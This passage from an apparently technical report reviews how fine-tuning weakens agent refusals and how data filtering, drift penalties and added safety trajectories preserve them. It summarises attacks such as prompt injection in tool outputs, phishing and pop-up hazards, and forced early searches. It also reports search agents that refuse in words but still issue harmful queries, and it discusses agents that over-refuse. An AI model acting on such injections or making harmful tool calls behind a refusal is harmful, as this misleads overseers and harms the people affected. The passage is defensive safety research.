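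After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama-2-7b-Chat gave fully harmful answers to 13% of harmful requests. The rate was 67% after training instead on the 100 examples that scored highest on a comparison of gradients, and 4% after training on the 100 that scored lowest. A related method that compared activations selected 100 examples that led to a rate of 71%. Many of the damaging examples were lists or maths problems.

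Developers should not treat that pattern as a rule about topics. Random maths examples were more damaging than random instruction data in the study by He and colleagues, but Cao and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. Even the same model and dataset can give different results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. In the study by Cao and colleagues, training on GSM8K left the same model's refusals intact. The training settings or the safety tests must account for some of the difference.

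In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made gradient scoring practical for large datasets by using a model with 0.6 billion parameters and calculating gradients only for its last four blocks of layers. Scoring all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers and trained three small models on the rest. For comparison, they separately removed the 20% that a language-model judge rated least safe. The table shows how often an attack that adds an optimised string of text to each request got harmful answers, averaged over three seeds.

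| Model | All data | Judge's choice removed | Gradient choice removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48% | 46% | 41% |

Gradient filtering helped all three models and largely preserved their scores on knowledge, coding and maths. It also did better than He and colleagues' method, while the judge made little difference. These results are more useful to a developer than evidence that a method can find damaging examples, because they show what happens after removing them. But the benefit was moderate, and the test used a deliberate attack instead of plain harmful requests.

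Some of the removed examples look like good training data for an agent. The filter more often removed examples with Python errors in one group of maths problems, and simple requests to write a function in another group. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct examples may reinforce immediate compliance, but they stress that these patterns don't establish a cause. An agent needs to see failed tool calls to learn how to recover from them, so removing trajectories that contain them could lower its task success rate. The researchers propose screening agent data this way but haven't tested it.

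Other methods use different signals:

- *DataShield* (2026) ranks examples by how far they shift the model's activations in a direction associated with compliance.
- *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) also scores examples by their activations and was able to find damaging subsets of Alpaca and Dolly.
- *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) introduces a score for whether an example moves the weights in directions linked to danger rather than safety.
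- *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a method that skips examples with unusually large gradients during training, so it needs no harmful or safe reference examples.

To apply any of these methods to agents, a developer would have to choose between scoring single steps and scoring whole trajectories, and nobody yet knows which works better. A chat example usually has one response, while a trajectory may have thirty, most of which open with a routine command. A fair trial would train one agent on the filtered trajectories and another on a random subset of the same size, then compare their refusals and task success.

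### LoRA, learning rate and number of steps

Cao and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on chat data weakened refusals more than LoRA did. LoRA does not guarantee safety, however, since Dixit used it for every fine-tuned model and still found safety losses. A developer who can reach the required task success with LoRA has some reason to prefer it, but no study has compared the two methods on the same agent trajectories.

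A lower learning rate makes smaller changes to the weights at each step. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025), harmfulness rose to a plateau when the learning rate exceeded $5\times10^{-5}$. That experiment used chat examples selected for the damage they do, so the threshold may not apply to ordinary trajectories. LoRA also typically needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, so a rate that is safe for one may be wrong for the other. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports that varying the learning rate and the number of passes over the data trades learning against forgetting, which was measured partly with safety tests.

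Shorter training is not reliably safer. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) contrasts an earlier study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one and five passes over the data with another in which it generally rose with more passes. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), safety generally fell during the first two passes and then improved. Two 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they began, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended safer, and a small Llama model became more harmful. These models were trained with LoRA on simple question-answering tasks. A model that has learned to reply with one word could seem safe because its answers are too short to help anyone, so the recovery may not carry over to agents.

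Stopping early could therefore leave an agent near its least safe point. It is better to save several checkpoints, measure refusals and task success at each, and choose among those that perform the task well enough.

### Penalties for drifting from the parent

A drift penalty discourages the model from changing more than it has to. The usual form adds a term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta,\theta_0)$$

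The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the token probabilities of the model in training, $\theta$, have moved from those of the parent, $\theta_0$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the two models closer together. With LoRA, computing this divergence takes little extra memory, because switching off the added matrices turns the model back into its parent.

Developers usually calculate the penalty on the training data. If those data are harmless trajectories, the penalty never directly compares the fine-tuned model's responses to harmful requests with the parent's. It protects refusals only if staying close to the parent on harmless tasks also keeps the model close on harmful ones. The penalty can also hinder learning of the agent task, since the parent may give the right actions a low probability.

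*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025; published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) measured both the benefit and the drawback. It studied emergent misalignment, in which training on subtly harmful examples from one field makes a model misbehave in unrelated ones. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice, then tested it with open-ended questions. This training data was worse than that of the honest developer in this report, and the test did not measure refusals by agents.

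The researchers compared the KL penalty with several other defences:

- An activation penalty discourages changes to the model's activations instead of its token probabilities.
- Preventive steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have less reason to move that way themselves.
- An inoculation prompt tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, and developers remove it afterwards.
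- Selected ordinary examples, equal to 5% of the data, are ones that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than an aligned model does. The researchers excluded refusals from them.

The first column of results gives the share of misaligned answers, averaged over the four harmful datasets. The other columns give accuracy after training on harmless tasks.

| Defence | Misaligned answers | Arithmetic with swapped operators | Questions in Faroese | Maths by reinforcement learning |
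|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Activation penalty | 18.8% | 37.7% | 39.5% | Not reported |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |
| Selected ordinary examples | 1.0% | 38.5% | 40.3% | Not reported |

The KL penalty prevented most of the misalignment but stopped the model from learning arithmetic in which familiar symbols had new meanings. It did not interfere with learning on the Faroese questions, so its effect on learning depends on the task. An unfamiliar tool-call format might be more like the arithmetic than the Faroese questions. Preventive steering worked even better after SFT but ruined reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues preferred the selected examples overall, because these prevented misalignment without stopping the model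 from learning the harmless tasks. Each score comes from a single run, except for the reinforcement-learning results, which used a smaller model and three seeds.

Narrower constraints might interfere less with learning the task. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) proposes applying a KL penalty only to safety-related tokens, and tests this on sentiment, news and maths data that also contain some harmful examples. *RefusalGuard* instead protects the parts of the model's internal representations that support refusal. On GSM8K, it preserved refusals much better than plain LoRA did, with competitive accuracy. The activation penalty in the table did not reduce emergent misalignment, so it seems to matter what is constrained.

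All of Plaut's DPO runs on agent tasks included a drift penalty, so they can't show how much of the models' caution survived because of that penalty.

Writer's Palmyra x6 is closer to the situation of a developer who fine-tunes on trajectories. The company started from GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, and used a KL penalty with $\lambda=0.1$, a very low learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and one pass over the data. It also gave less weight to tokens to which the model assigned low probability. Du and colleagues don't give the size of the dataset, but a stricter filter kept 240 trajectories, or 37%, which implies a small dataset of about 650.

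They then tested the model on FORTRESS, a set of 500 expert-written misuse prompts with harmless counterparts. The parent scored 58.4 out of 100 for safety, and Palmyra x6 scored 55.4. On the harmless prompts, the parent scored 97.2 and Palmyra x6 scored 97.4. The three-point drop in safety could be due to chance with only 500 prompts, and it is far smaller than most losses in the study by Hahm and colleagues. Palmyra x6 scored 67.0 for safety with the system message that Writer adds in its product, but Du and colleagues give no score for the parent with the same message.

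This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the penalty preserved refusals, and Du and colleagues note that they haven't tested this rigorously. They report no FORTRESS score for a model trained without the penalty, so the low learning rate or the small dataset may have preserved refusals instead. FORTRESS also tests only written answers, not tool use.

Training with a drift penalty or a lower learning rate can also seem safe because the agent has learned little. The main task comparison for Palmyra x6 is with Writer's previous default model instead of GLM-5.2, so the gain from fine-tuning is unclear. A developer testing either setting should therefore compare runs that reach the same task success rate, even if one needs more steps. If the run with the gentler setting still refuses more harmful tasks at that success rate, the setting has protected refusals and not just slowed the training.

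## Adding safety trajectories to the training data

The most direct repair is to add examples of refusing harmful tasks and handling risks safely, which ordinary agent datasets lack. Three research teams have tried this since 2025, and their agents refused or avoided far more harm than the parent models did. The effect on ordinary work is much less certain. One team's agent did its tasks as well as a version trained without the safety data. But when other researchers later trained a model on another team's dataset, the model's success on multi-turn tool tasks fell from 64% to 17%.

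### From a harmful task to a training example

The method has five steps:

1. Write harmful tasks that the agent could carry out with its own tools.
2. Record refusals of those tasks in the agent's own format. Also record safe continuations, in which the agent meets a danger during a legitimate task, avoids it and finishes the task.
3. Filter out examples in which the agent did the wrong thing.
4. Choose what share of the training data the safety trajectories should make up.
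5. Mix them with the ordinary trajectories and train as before.

In the format of the kettle task, a refusal takes one step. If a user asks for fake one-star reviews of a rival's kettle, the recorded response might be `exit(message="I can't help with fake reviews.")`. A safe continuation takes more steps. For example, if the user wants the cheapest kettle and a pop-up on the product page asks for an email password, the agent closes the pop-up and puts the kettle in the basket.

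With these examples in the data, the training loss rises if the model gives refusals a low probability.

When simply asked for harmful agent tasks, a language model often writes ones that don't fit the tools or that leave out necessary details. An agent trained to refuse those might learn to decline impossible tasks instead of harmful ones. In *AgentAlign*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore started from chains of actions. They defined 42 general actions, such as searching the web or managing files, and had a language model propose sequences of one to five actions that could serve a harmful purpose. After they discarded the implausible sequences by hand, 240 remained. They then replaced each action with a specific tool, so that a web search might use Google, Bing or Baidu, and had a language model write a request that needed those tools. With three tools for each action, a chain of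 four actions gives $3^4 = 81$ combinations of tools.

The same chains also produced harmless requests. A stalker and a wedding planner, for instance, might both look up an address and send a message. The researchers also added borderline requests from fields such as security testing and medical research. Pairing harmful and harmless requests that use the same tools should teach a model to consider a request's purpose instead of refusing whenever certain tools appear.

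Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model that refuses most harmful agent tasks, wrote the refusals. Mistral Large, which refuses almost none, tried out the requests so the researchers could remove those with missing details. It also carried out the harmless tasks using simulated tools. The researchers dropped any harmless task Mistral Large refused and any harmful one Haiku agreed to do. Three people then checked a sample of 100 requests, and a majority accepted 93.

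Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, made safe continuations for SCOPE, an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. They began with ordinary tasks that a program could check for success, then added one of five hazards to each:

- a deceptive pop-up
- on-screen text that asks for an unauthorised action
- a phishing copy of a website
- login details that have nothing to do with the task
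- a note containing malicious instructions

The user's goal and the success check stayed the same. An agent can trigger a hazard and then undo the visible damage, so a detector looked for the forbidden action after every step. Each trajectory's score was

$$r = r_c\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

where $r_c$ is the task score from 0 to 1, and $h_t$ is 1 if the agent triggered the hazard at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A single mistake makes the whole score 0, and so does avoiding the hazard by giving up. Qwen3.7-Plus, a larger model, attempted 914 of these tasks, and 460 of its trajectories recognised the risk and completed the task safely.

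### What 81 refusals changed

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 2,199 ordinary trajectories, the 460 safe continuations, and 81 hand-selected refusals. Refusals made up 3% of the 2,740 trajectories. To find out what each part contributed, they trained other versions on different mixtures for the same number of steps. They measured task success on OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop tasks, and attack avoidance on the 300 OS-BLIND tasks, where the instruction is harmless but carrying it out involves a danger.

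| Training data | Task success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary trajectories only | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary and safe continuations | 53.2% | 13.0% |
| Ordinary and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary and a larger number of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

Almost all of the gain in avoidance came from the refusals. The agent avoided harm in 39 of the 300 tasks without them and in 199 with them. Kang and colleagues argue that the parent model could already refuse, and that the 81 examples taught it when to stop a task. This fits the evidence from chat models that fine-tuning weakens the link between recognising harm and refusing, and that as few as ten safety examples can restore it.

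The safe continuations had a smaller effect. Kang and colleagues argue that they help to preserve task success, because replacing them with more refusals cut the success rate from 49.7% to 43.2%. But leaving them out without replacing them cut it by only 1.2 points, or about four tasks, so the extra refusals may have lowered success more than the loss of the safe continuations did. Even the 6.5-point drop could be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 7 points if the two runs are treated as independent, and the researchers list only one training seed.

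The avoidance score has a more serious weakness, which Kang and colleagues acknowledge. It is 100% minus the attack success rate, so it counts three outcomes as success: the agent finishes the task safely, refuses it, or gets stuck before it can do any harm. An agent that refused every OS-BLIND task would score 100%, although every instruction in the set is harmless. The OSWorld results show that SCOPE did not start refusing routine work, but few routine tasks look risky, so the results don't show whether the agent refuses harmless tasks that do. Neither test contains openly harmful requests, so neither shows whether the agent would refuse them. A developer who copies this recipe should count the three outcomes separately and add a test of openly harmful requests.

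The researchers then trained the agent with reinforcement learning on 961 new ordinary tasks, rewarding only task completion. Task success rose from 49.7% to 54.2%, and attack avoidance fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. That fall amounts to six tasks and could easily be due to chance. The training did not penalize drift from the starting model, but it limited change in other ways, with at most 100 rounds of updates and a low learning rate of $2\times10^{-7}$. A longer run might reduce attack avoidance further.

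### When the ordinary data does the damage

*AgentDoG 1.5* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used several hundred times as many safety trajectories as SCOPE had refusals. The researchers generated harmless tool-use trajectories and had a language model insert a risk into the user's request, a tool's description, a tool call or a tool's response. The language model then wrote a safe version, which refuses the harmful part but still attempts the rest of the task. The team's AgentDoG 1.5 model, a small model trained to judge trajectories, checked the results, and 28,705 of 32,787 passed. To prevent over-refusal, the researchers added 50,000 harmless trajectories from three public tool-use datasets, so the safety trajectories made up 36% of the mix.

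The table compares four versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The first two result columns come from AgentHarm's harmful tasks. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether malicious text in tool outputs can hijack an agent, but the table shows task success when there is no attack. The last column is accuracy on all of BFCL, not only its multi-turn part.

| Training data | Refusal rate | Harm score | AgentDojo | AgentDyn | BFCL |
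|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (parent model) | 28.4% | 57.5% | 77.2% | 49.4% | 76.0% |
| Tool data only | 27.8% | 45.6% | 36.1% | 25.0% | 83.2% |
| Tool data and unfiltered safety data | 62.5% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 6.1% | 78.7% |
| Tool data and filtered safety data | 75.0% | 20.3% | 42.5% | 6.1% | 81.1% |

The filtered data raised the refusal rate from 28% to 75%. Filtering seems to have been worthwhile, since it removed only an eighth of the safety trajectories and added 12.5 points to the refusal rate. The tool data alone barely affected refusals, which went from 50 of 176 tasks to 49. This is another exception to the pattern Hahm and colleagues found. The harm score still fell, probably because the agent had become less capable. Its score on AgentHarm's harmless tasks dropped from 84% to 63%, then recovered to 83% when the safety trajectories were added.

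The final agent was much worse than its parent at ordinary tasks on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, but the safety data caused only part of the decline. On AgentDojo, the tool data alone cut success from 77% to 36%, and adding the filtered safety data raised it slightly. On AgentDyn, the tool data lowered success by 24 points and the safety data lowered it by another 19. Two of the three public datasets date from 2023, so a 2026 model may have lost some of its skill by imitating them. BFCL accuracy improved in all three fine-tuned versions, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the decline.

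The loss of ability also makes some of the safety results look better than they are, because an agent that gets almost nothing done is hard to misuse. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the parent and 1% against the final agent, but the final agent completed only 2.5% of its proper tasks while under attack.

Without the version trained only on tool data, readers would probably have attributed the entire loss to the safety trajectories. Anyone who adds safety trajectories should also train a control on the tool data alone.

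### Why two tests of AgentAlign disagree

The full AgentAlign dataset has 18,749 examples, including 4,010 from public tool-use datasets. Zhang, Yin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on it and tested them on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and their harmless counterparts. One of the models, Functionary, was already an agent that its makers had fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to use tools, so it most closely matches the case of a developer repairing a finished agent's safety.

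| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 0.0% → 79.5% | 69.1% → 63.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 21.6% → 85.8% | 53.4% → 64.2% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Functionary-Small-v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 45.9% → 53.5% | 0.6% → 12.5% |

The researchers conclude that the method reduces usefulness only slightly and sometimes increases it. This result depends on the harmless examples. When the researchers removed the ones they had generated, Qwen's score on harmless tasks fell from 64% to about 35%. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests raised the fine-tuned Qwen model's refusal rate on those requests to 97%, but the model then also refused 29% of harmless tasks.

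Sun and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B on the same dataset, with one pass of full fine-tuning. The share of their own harmful requests that the model handled safely at the start of a session rose from 44% to 91%, and on AgentHarm the share rose from 61% to 100%. But its accuracy fell from 64% to 17% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks (from 128 tasks to 34) and from 86% to 65% on API-Bank, which compares an agent's tool calls with the correct ones. Sun and colleagues report that the model had become overly cautious and largely stopped calling tools.

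They attribute the disagreement to the choice of test. Zhang, Yin and colleagues measured usefulness only on AgentHarm's harmless tasks, whereas BFCL requires a longer series of correct tool calls and checks the final state. This is plausible, because AgentHarm's tasks resemble the ones generated for AgentAlign's training data. Both consist of a single request and a few simulated tools.

Partial credit is a less likely explanation. An agent that gets four of five steps right can score well on AgentHarm but fail a BFCL task outright, so a model could in theory get worse without a visible drop in its AgentHarm score. But the share of harmless AgentHarm tasks with a perfect score stayed at 36% for Ministral and rose for the other two models.

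The parent models may also matter. Qwen2.5 and Functionary were weak at AgentHarm's harmless tasks, so they could learn something from Mistral Large's trajectories. Qwen3-4B is newer and was already good at calling tools, so imitating an older model was more likely to make it worse. If this is right, part of the damage came from the harmless examples, not the refusals. Sun and colleagues did not train a version on the harmless examples alone, which would have shown how much each contributed. The AgentDoG results give some evidence for this concern, since tool data alone halved a newer Qwen model's success on AgentDojo. They also show that a developer can add safety trajectories without BFCL accuracy collapsing.

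A developer should therefore not assume that AgentAlign won't hurt a strong parent model, or that refusals caused the damage. The result does show that the harmless counterparts of a safety test's tasks are a poor measure of task success. The developer needs to test the agent on the work it will really do, preferably with long tasks.

Untrained agents become safer after a few ordinary tasks, but in the later test the agent trained on AgentAlign became somewhat less safe. It handled 91% of harmful requests safely at the start of a session and 82% after five ordinary tasks. AgentAlign pairs each harmful request directly with a refusal, so the model may have learned to refuse mainly at the start of a session. Placing some harmful requests after ordinary tasks in the training data might help, but Sun and colleagues did not try this.

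### How large a share to use

The share of safety data varies widely between projects. Fara-1.5, a family of Microsoft web agents trained from Qwen3.5 models, is at the low end. Safety and instruction-following examples together make up about 0.1% of its roughly 1.95 million training samples (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, *Fara-1.5*, 2026).

| Training data | Safety examples | Share | Counted in |
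|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 | Refusals and safe continuations | 36% | Trajectories |
| AgentAlign | Refusals | At least 26% | Examples |
| SCOPE | Refusals | 3% | Trajectories |
| SCOPE | Safe continuations | 17% | Trajectories |
| Fara-1.5 | Refusals and instruction-following examples | 0.1% | Steps |

These percentages are not directly comparable because the projects count different things. SCOPE's refusals are 3% of its trajectories, but training treats every step as a separate example, and a refusal may take only one step. One of SCOPE's published spreadsheet trajectories took 15. If all the other trajectories were that long and every refusal took one step, refusals would make up only about 0.2% of the steps:

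$$\frac{81}{81+15\times 2659}\approx 0.002$$

By this count, SCOPE's share of refusals is close to Fara-1.5's.

Fara-1.5's 0.1% also excludes much of the data that taught the model caution. The team rejected ordinary trajectories in which the agent took an irreversible step, such as submitting a purchase, without the user's permission, or failed to ask for missing personal details when it should have. Examples of stopping to ask therefore appeared throughout the model's ordinary training data. They serve much the same purpose as safe continuations, but they don't teach the model to refuse a harmful request.

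Some of Fara-1.5's refusals don't teach that either. One group pairs an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, so the correct response is to decline because the action is impossible. The other group consists of reworded versions of harmful web tasks. Awadallah and colleagues chose the proportions of the whole mix for accuracy on agent tasks, without letting core skills such as finding buttons on a screen suffer. One large developer therefore chose the 0.1% for reasons other than safety, and it is not a recommended minimum.

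The quality of the safety examples can matter more than their share. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, fine-tuned chat models on seven ordinary tasks, including maths, medical questions, code and translation. They mixed in one safety example for every 100 task examples. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe response, averaged over the seven tasks and three test sets, was as follows:

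| Safety examples (1 per 100 task examples) | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Random, from BeaverTails | 59.2% |
| Selected, from BeaverTails | 13.7% |
| Random, from Aegis | 7.5% |
| Selected, from Aegis | 4.3% |

BeaverTails and Aegis are both public safety datasets, but adding random examples from BeaverTails nearly tripled the rate of unsafe responses. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noisy data. The selected examples were all refusals of harmful requests, so some of the improvement came from excluding other kinds of examples. Increasing the share of random BeaverTails examples made the model less safe. With better data, a higher share generally reduced unsafe responses but increased over-refusal.

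No agent study in this group varied the share of refusals over a wide range while keeping everything else fixed. Zhang, Yin and colleagues chose AgentAlign's ratio from pilot experiments but do not report the results. The best guide is SCOPE, where the extra refusals did not improve avoidance further and may have reduced task success. A sensible approach is to start with several dozen varied refusals, add more only while the refusal rate on the tuning tasks keeps rising, and check over-refusal and task success each time.

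### Whether chat refusals can stand in for agent refusals

Chat refusals are easy to add because public datasets contain many thousands of them, so a developer need not write any new tasks. In DataRx, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that adding refusals can protect a chat model's safety during training on ordinary tasks, while accuracy on those tasks generally changes by no more than about 2 points. But they tested neither agent trajectories nor harmful tasks with tools.

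Their results for code, which is the closest to agent work, are mixed. Random Aegis examples reduced Llama's unsafe responses after maths training from 31% to 5%, but after code training only from 28% to 22%. For Mistral-7B, the rate after code training barely changed, from 82% to 81%, but for Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 21% to 3%. Chat refusals may therefore protect a model less when the training data looks very different from chat, although one code dataset is weak evidence.

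Adding more chat refusals may do little to make agents safer. The parent models have already had extensive safety training in chat, and much of it fails to carry over to tools, so more chat refusals would mostly reinforce what the models already do in chat. During fine-tuning, a model could also learn to refuse in chat format and act in agent format, since the training data would contain no refusals alongside a list of tools.

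A compromise that takes little work is to put harmful requests from a chat dataset into the agent's format, with its standing instructions, tool specifications and style of refusal. In the DataRx experiments, rewriting safety examples in the style of the task data reduced unsafe responses on average for all three models and both datasets, compared with random examples in their original form. It did not help reliably after code training. Requests that only ask for information also don't cover harmful actions such as deleting files or sending money, so the developer would have to write some examples of those separately. A direct test would be to train one agent with chat refusals and another with the same number of agent refusals, then give both the same harmful tasks.

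Whichever source they use, developers should favour harmful requests that the model currently fails to refuse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues gave every example the same one-sentence refusal and compared requests that a model already refused with ones it answered. Training on the requests it answered led to fewer unsafe responses in all three models. Their full method makes the same comparison with the model's activations. It calculates a refusal score $R$ for a request and response, based on whether the activations are closer to those for typical refusals or typical harmful answers, and ranks each request $x$ by

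$$R(x,\,y_{\text{refusal}})-R(x,\,y_{\text{own}})$$

where $y_{\text{refusal}}$ is the refusal in the dataset and $y_{\text{own}}$ is what the model writes itself. A large difference means that the example would teach the model something new. For an agent, a simpler version needs no access to activations: run the parent model on the candidate harmful tasks in the agent's own format, and write refusals first for the ones it carries out.

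## Reinforcement learning on task success

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own scored attempts instead of recorded trajectories, so the developer has no examples to filter. It probably reduces refusals less than SFT does, but there is little direct evidence from agents. It also has its own risk, because an agent can keep refusing in words while making harmful tool calls.

### What a reward for success teaches

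The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_0\big)$$

Here $y$ is the model's attempt at task $x$, $r$ is the reward, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is its parent. The KL term penalises drift from the parent, and $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, as $\lambda$ does in SFT. When every task is harmless and the reward measures only success, a refusal gets no reward, like any other failure.

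An attempt can contain thousands of tokens but often earns a single reward at the end, so the algorithm needs a rule for sharing out the credit. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict the reward from each point in the attempt. A token gets a positive score, or advantage, if the attempt then turns out better than predicted. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It makes several attempts at the same task and gives every token in attempt $i$ the same advantage:

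$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both algorithms make tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, and both limit how much one update can change.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a harmless task that sounds dangerous, such as resetting a colleague's password. Four attempts succeed and get a reward of 1, and one refuses and gets 0. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so every token in the successful attempts gets an advantage of 0.5 and every token in the refusal gets −2. If all five attempts had succeeded, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the task. Direct pressure against refusing therefore comes only from tasks that the model sometimes refuses, much like the reworded requests in *Safety Offset Learning*.

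Ordinary tasks can also weaken caution indirectly, by rewarding agents for acting immediately. Kang and colleagues point out that training on task completion never shows an agent when to stop. *TAP* (2026) describes tasks in which acting directly is harmless about nine times in ten and causes harm otherwise. In a hypothetical example, acting directly earns 1 when it is harmless and 0 when it isn't, averaging 0.9, while checking first always earns 0.85 because it takes more steps. Training on the average reward then favours acting directly, even though this causes harm in a tenth of tasks. On the three benchmarks in *TAP*, acting directly earned more on average, and harmful episodes carried only 2% to 10% of the weight in the objective.

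*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) reports this kind of loss in an agent that handles prescription refill requests. After SFT, the agent asked an average of 2.8 questions per case. GRPO then raised its total reward but reduced its questions to 1.3 per case and its score on high-risk cases from 0.195 to 0.032. A version of GRPO with finer credit assignment maintained the high-risk score at an early checkpoint, but the score ended at 0.043. The caution that Plaut taught with DPO lasted much better, so that result does not guarantee that caution will survive reinforcement learning.

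The drift penalty restrains such changes only if $\beta$ is large enough. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derive the model that would maximise the objective. It gives each way of responding $y$ the probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

where $g(y)$ is that response's chance of success. Suppose one way of responding succeeds 1 percentage point more often than another. At $\beta=0.05$, its odds against the other rise by a factor of 1.2. At 0.01 the factor is 2.7, and at 0.001 it is about 22,000. Real training stops long before this optimum, but a very small $\beta$ clearly offers little protection.

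Writing $s(y)$ for the safety of a response, the change in average safety follows from the same formula:

$$\Delta S=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}[w]},\qquad w=e^{g/\beta}$$

The covariance is taken over the parent's responses. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is 0 and safety stays the same. Independence is plausible for maths problems but doubtful for search, where repeating the user's request in the query tends to find the answer but is also the least safe choice when the request is harmful. The formula also treats each request separately, but training a real model on one request changes the weights it uses for all the others.

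### Search agents that refuse and search anyway

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. The models learned to answer harmless factual questions by searching either a copy of Wikipedia or the web. They trained each model with PPO and with GRPO in both search settings, for a total of 16 runs with one seed each.

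They then gave the agents one-sentence harmful requests. A judge model rated how firmly the agent refused, how safe its whole response was, and how safe each search query was. Each rating is a score from 0 to 100, so a refusal score of 92 does not mean the agent refused 92% of requests. On a sample of 100 requests, the judge's ratings correlated well with people's (0.82 to 0.88), though people rated the responses somewhat less safe than the judge did.

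The agents refused ordinary harmful requests about as firmly as their parent models did. With Wikipedia search, Qwen 7B scored 91.8 before PPO and 92.5 after, and Llama scored 96.2 before and 97.1 after. The gap was larger with web search, where Qwen scored 95.8 before PPO and 91.1 after.

Yang and colleagues next made the agent search before it could begin a refusal. They used five methods, some of which need only a message from the user. The table gives scores for the PPO agents with Wikipedia search, and the early-search rows show averages across the five methods.

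| Agent | Refusal | Response safety | Query safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ordinary request | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, early search | 78.4 | 70.6 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3B, ordinary request | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, early search | 83.1 | 78.9 | 15.9 |

In the worst cases, query safety fell by 68.6% for Qwen (from 72.3 to 22.7) and by 69.6% for Llama (from 37.5 to 11.4, with web search). Yang and colleagues present these as falls relative to the parent models, but both figures compare the trained agent with and without the early search, so they measure the effect of that search, not of training.

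The parent models also write harmful queries when they have to search first. In other experiments in the same paper, Qwen's parent scored 36 to 37 for query safety in this condition, and Llama's scored 22 to 28. Those experiments used different samples of requests, so subtracting the scores gives only a rough estimate, which suggests that PPO lowered query safety by a few points for Qwen and perhaps ten for Llama. Yang and colleagues report that the trained agents' queries were consistently less safe than the parents', and that GRPO reduced safety more than PPO. The drop caused by training was still much smaller than 69%.

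The results without an early search may matter more to an honest developer. Llama scored 97 for refusal, but when it had web search, 57.1% of the queries it wrote for harmful requests were themselves harmful. Its parent model usually refused such requests outright and rarely searched. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent scored 94.5 for refusal but only 22.8 for query safety, so an evaluation that measured only refusals would have passed both agents.

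Refusing first did not prevent unsafe searches. When Qwen's response opened with a refusal followed immediately by a search, its refusal score stayed at 92.5, but its query safety fell to 46.0 and the safety of its whole response fell to 70.9. Tests of tool-using agents should therefore score tool calls separately from text and include cases in which a tool call comes first.

### Why the queries become harmful

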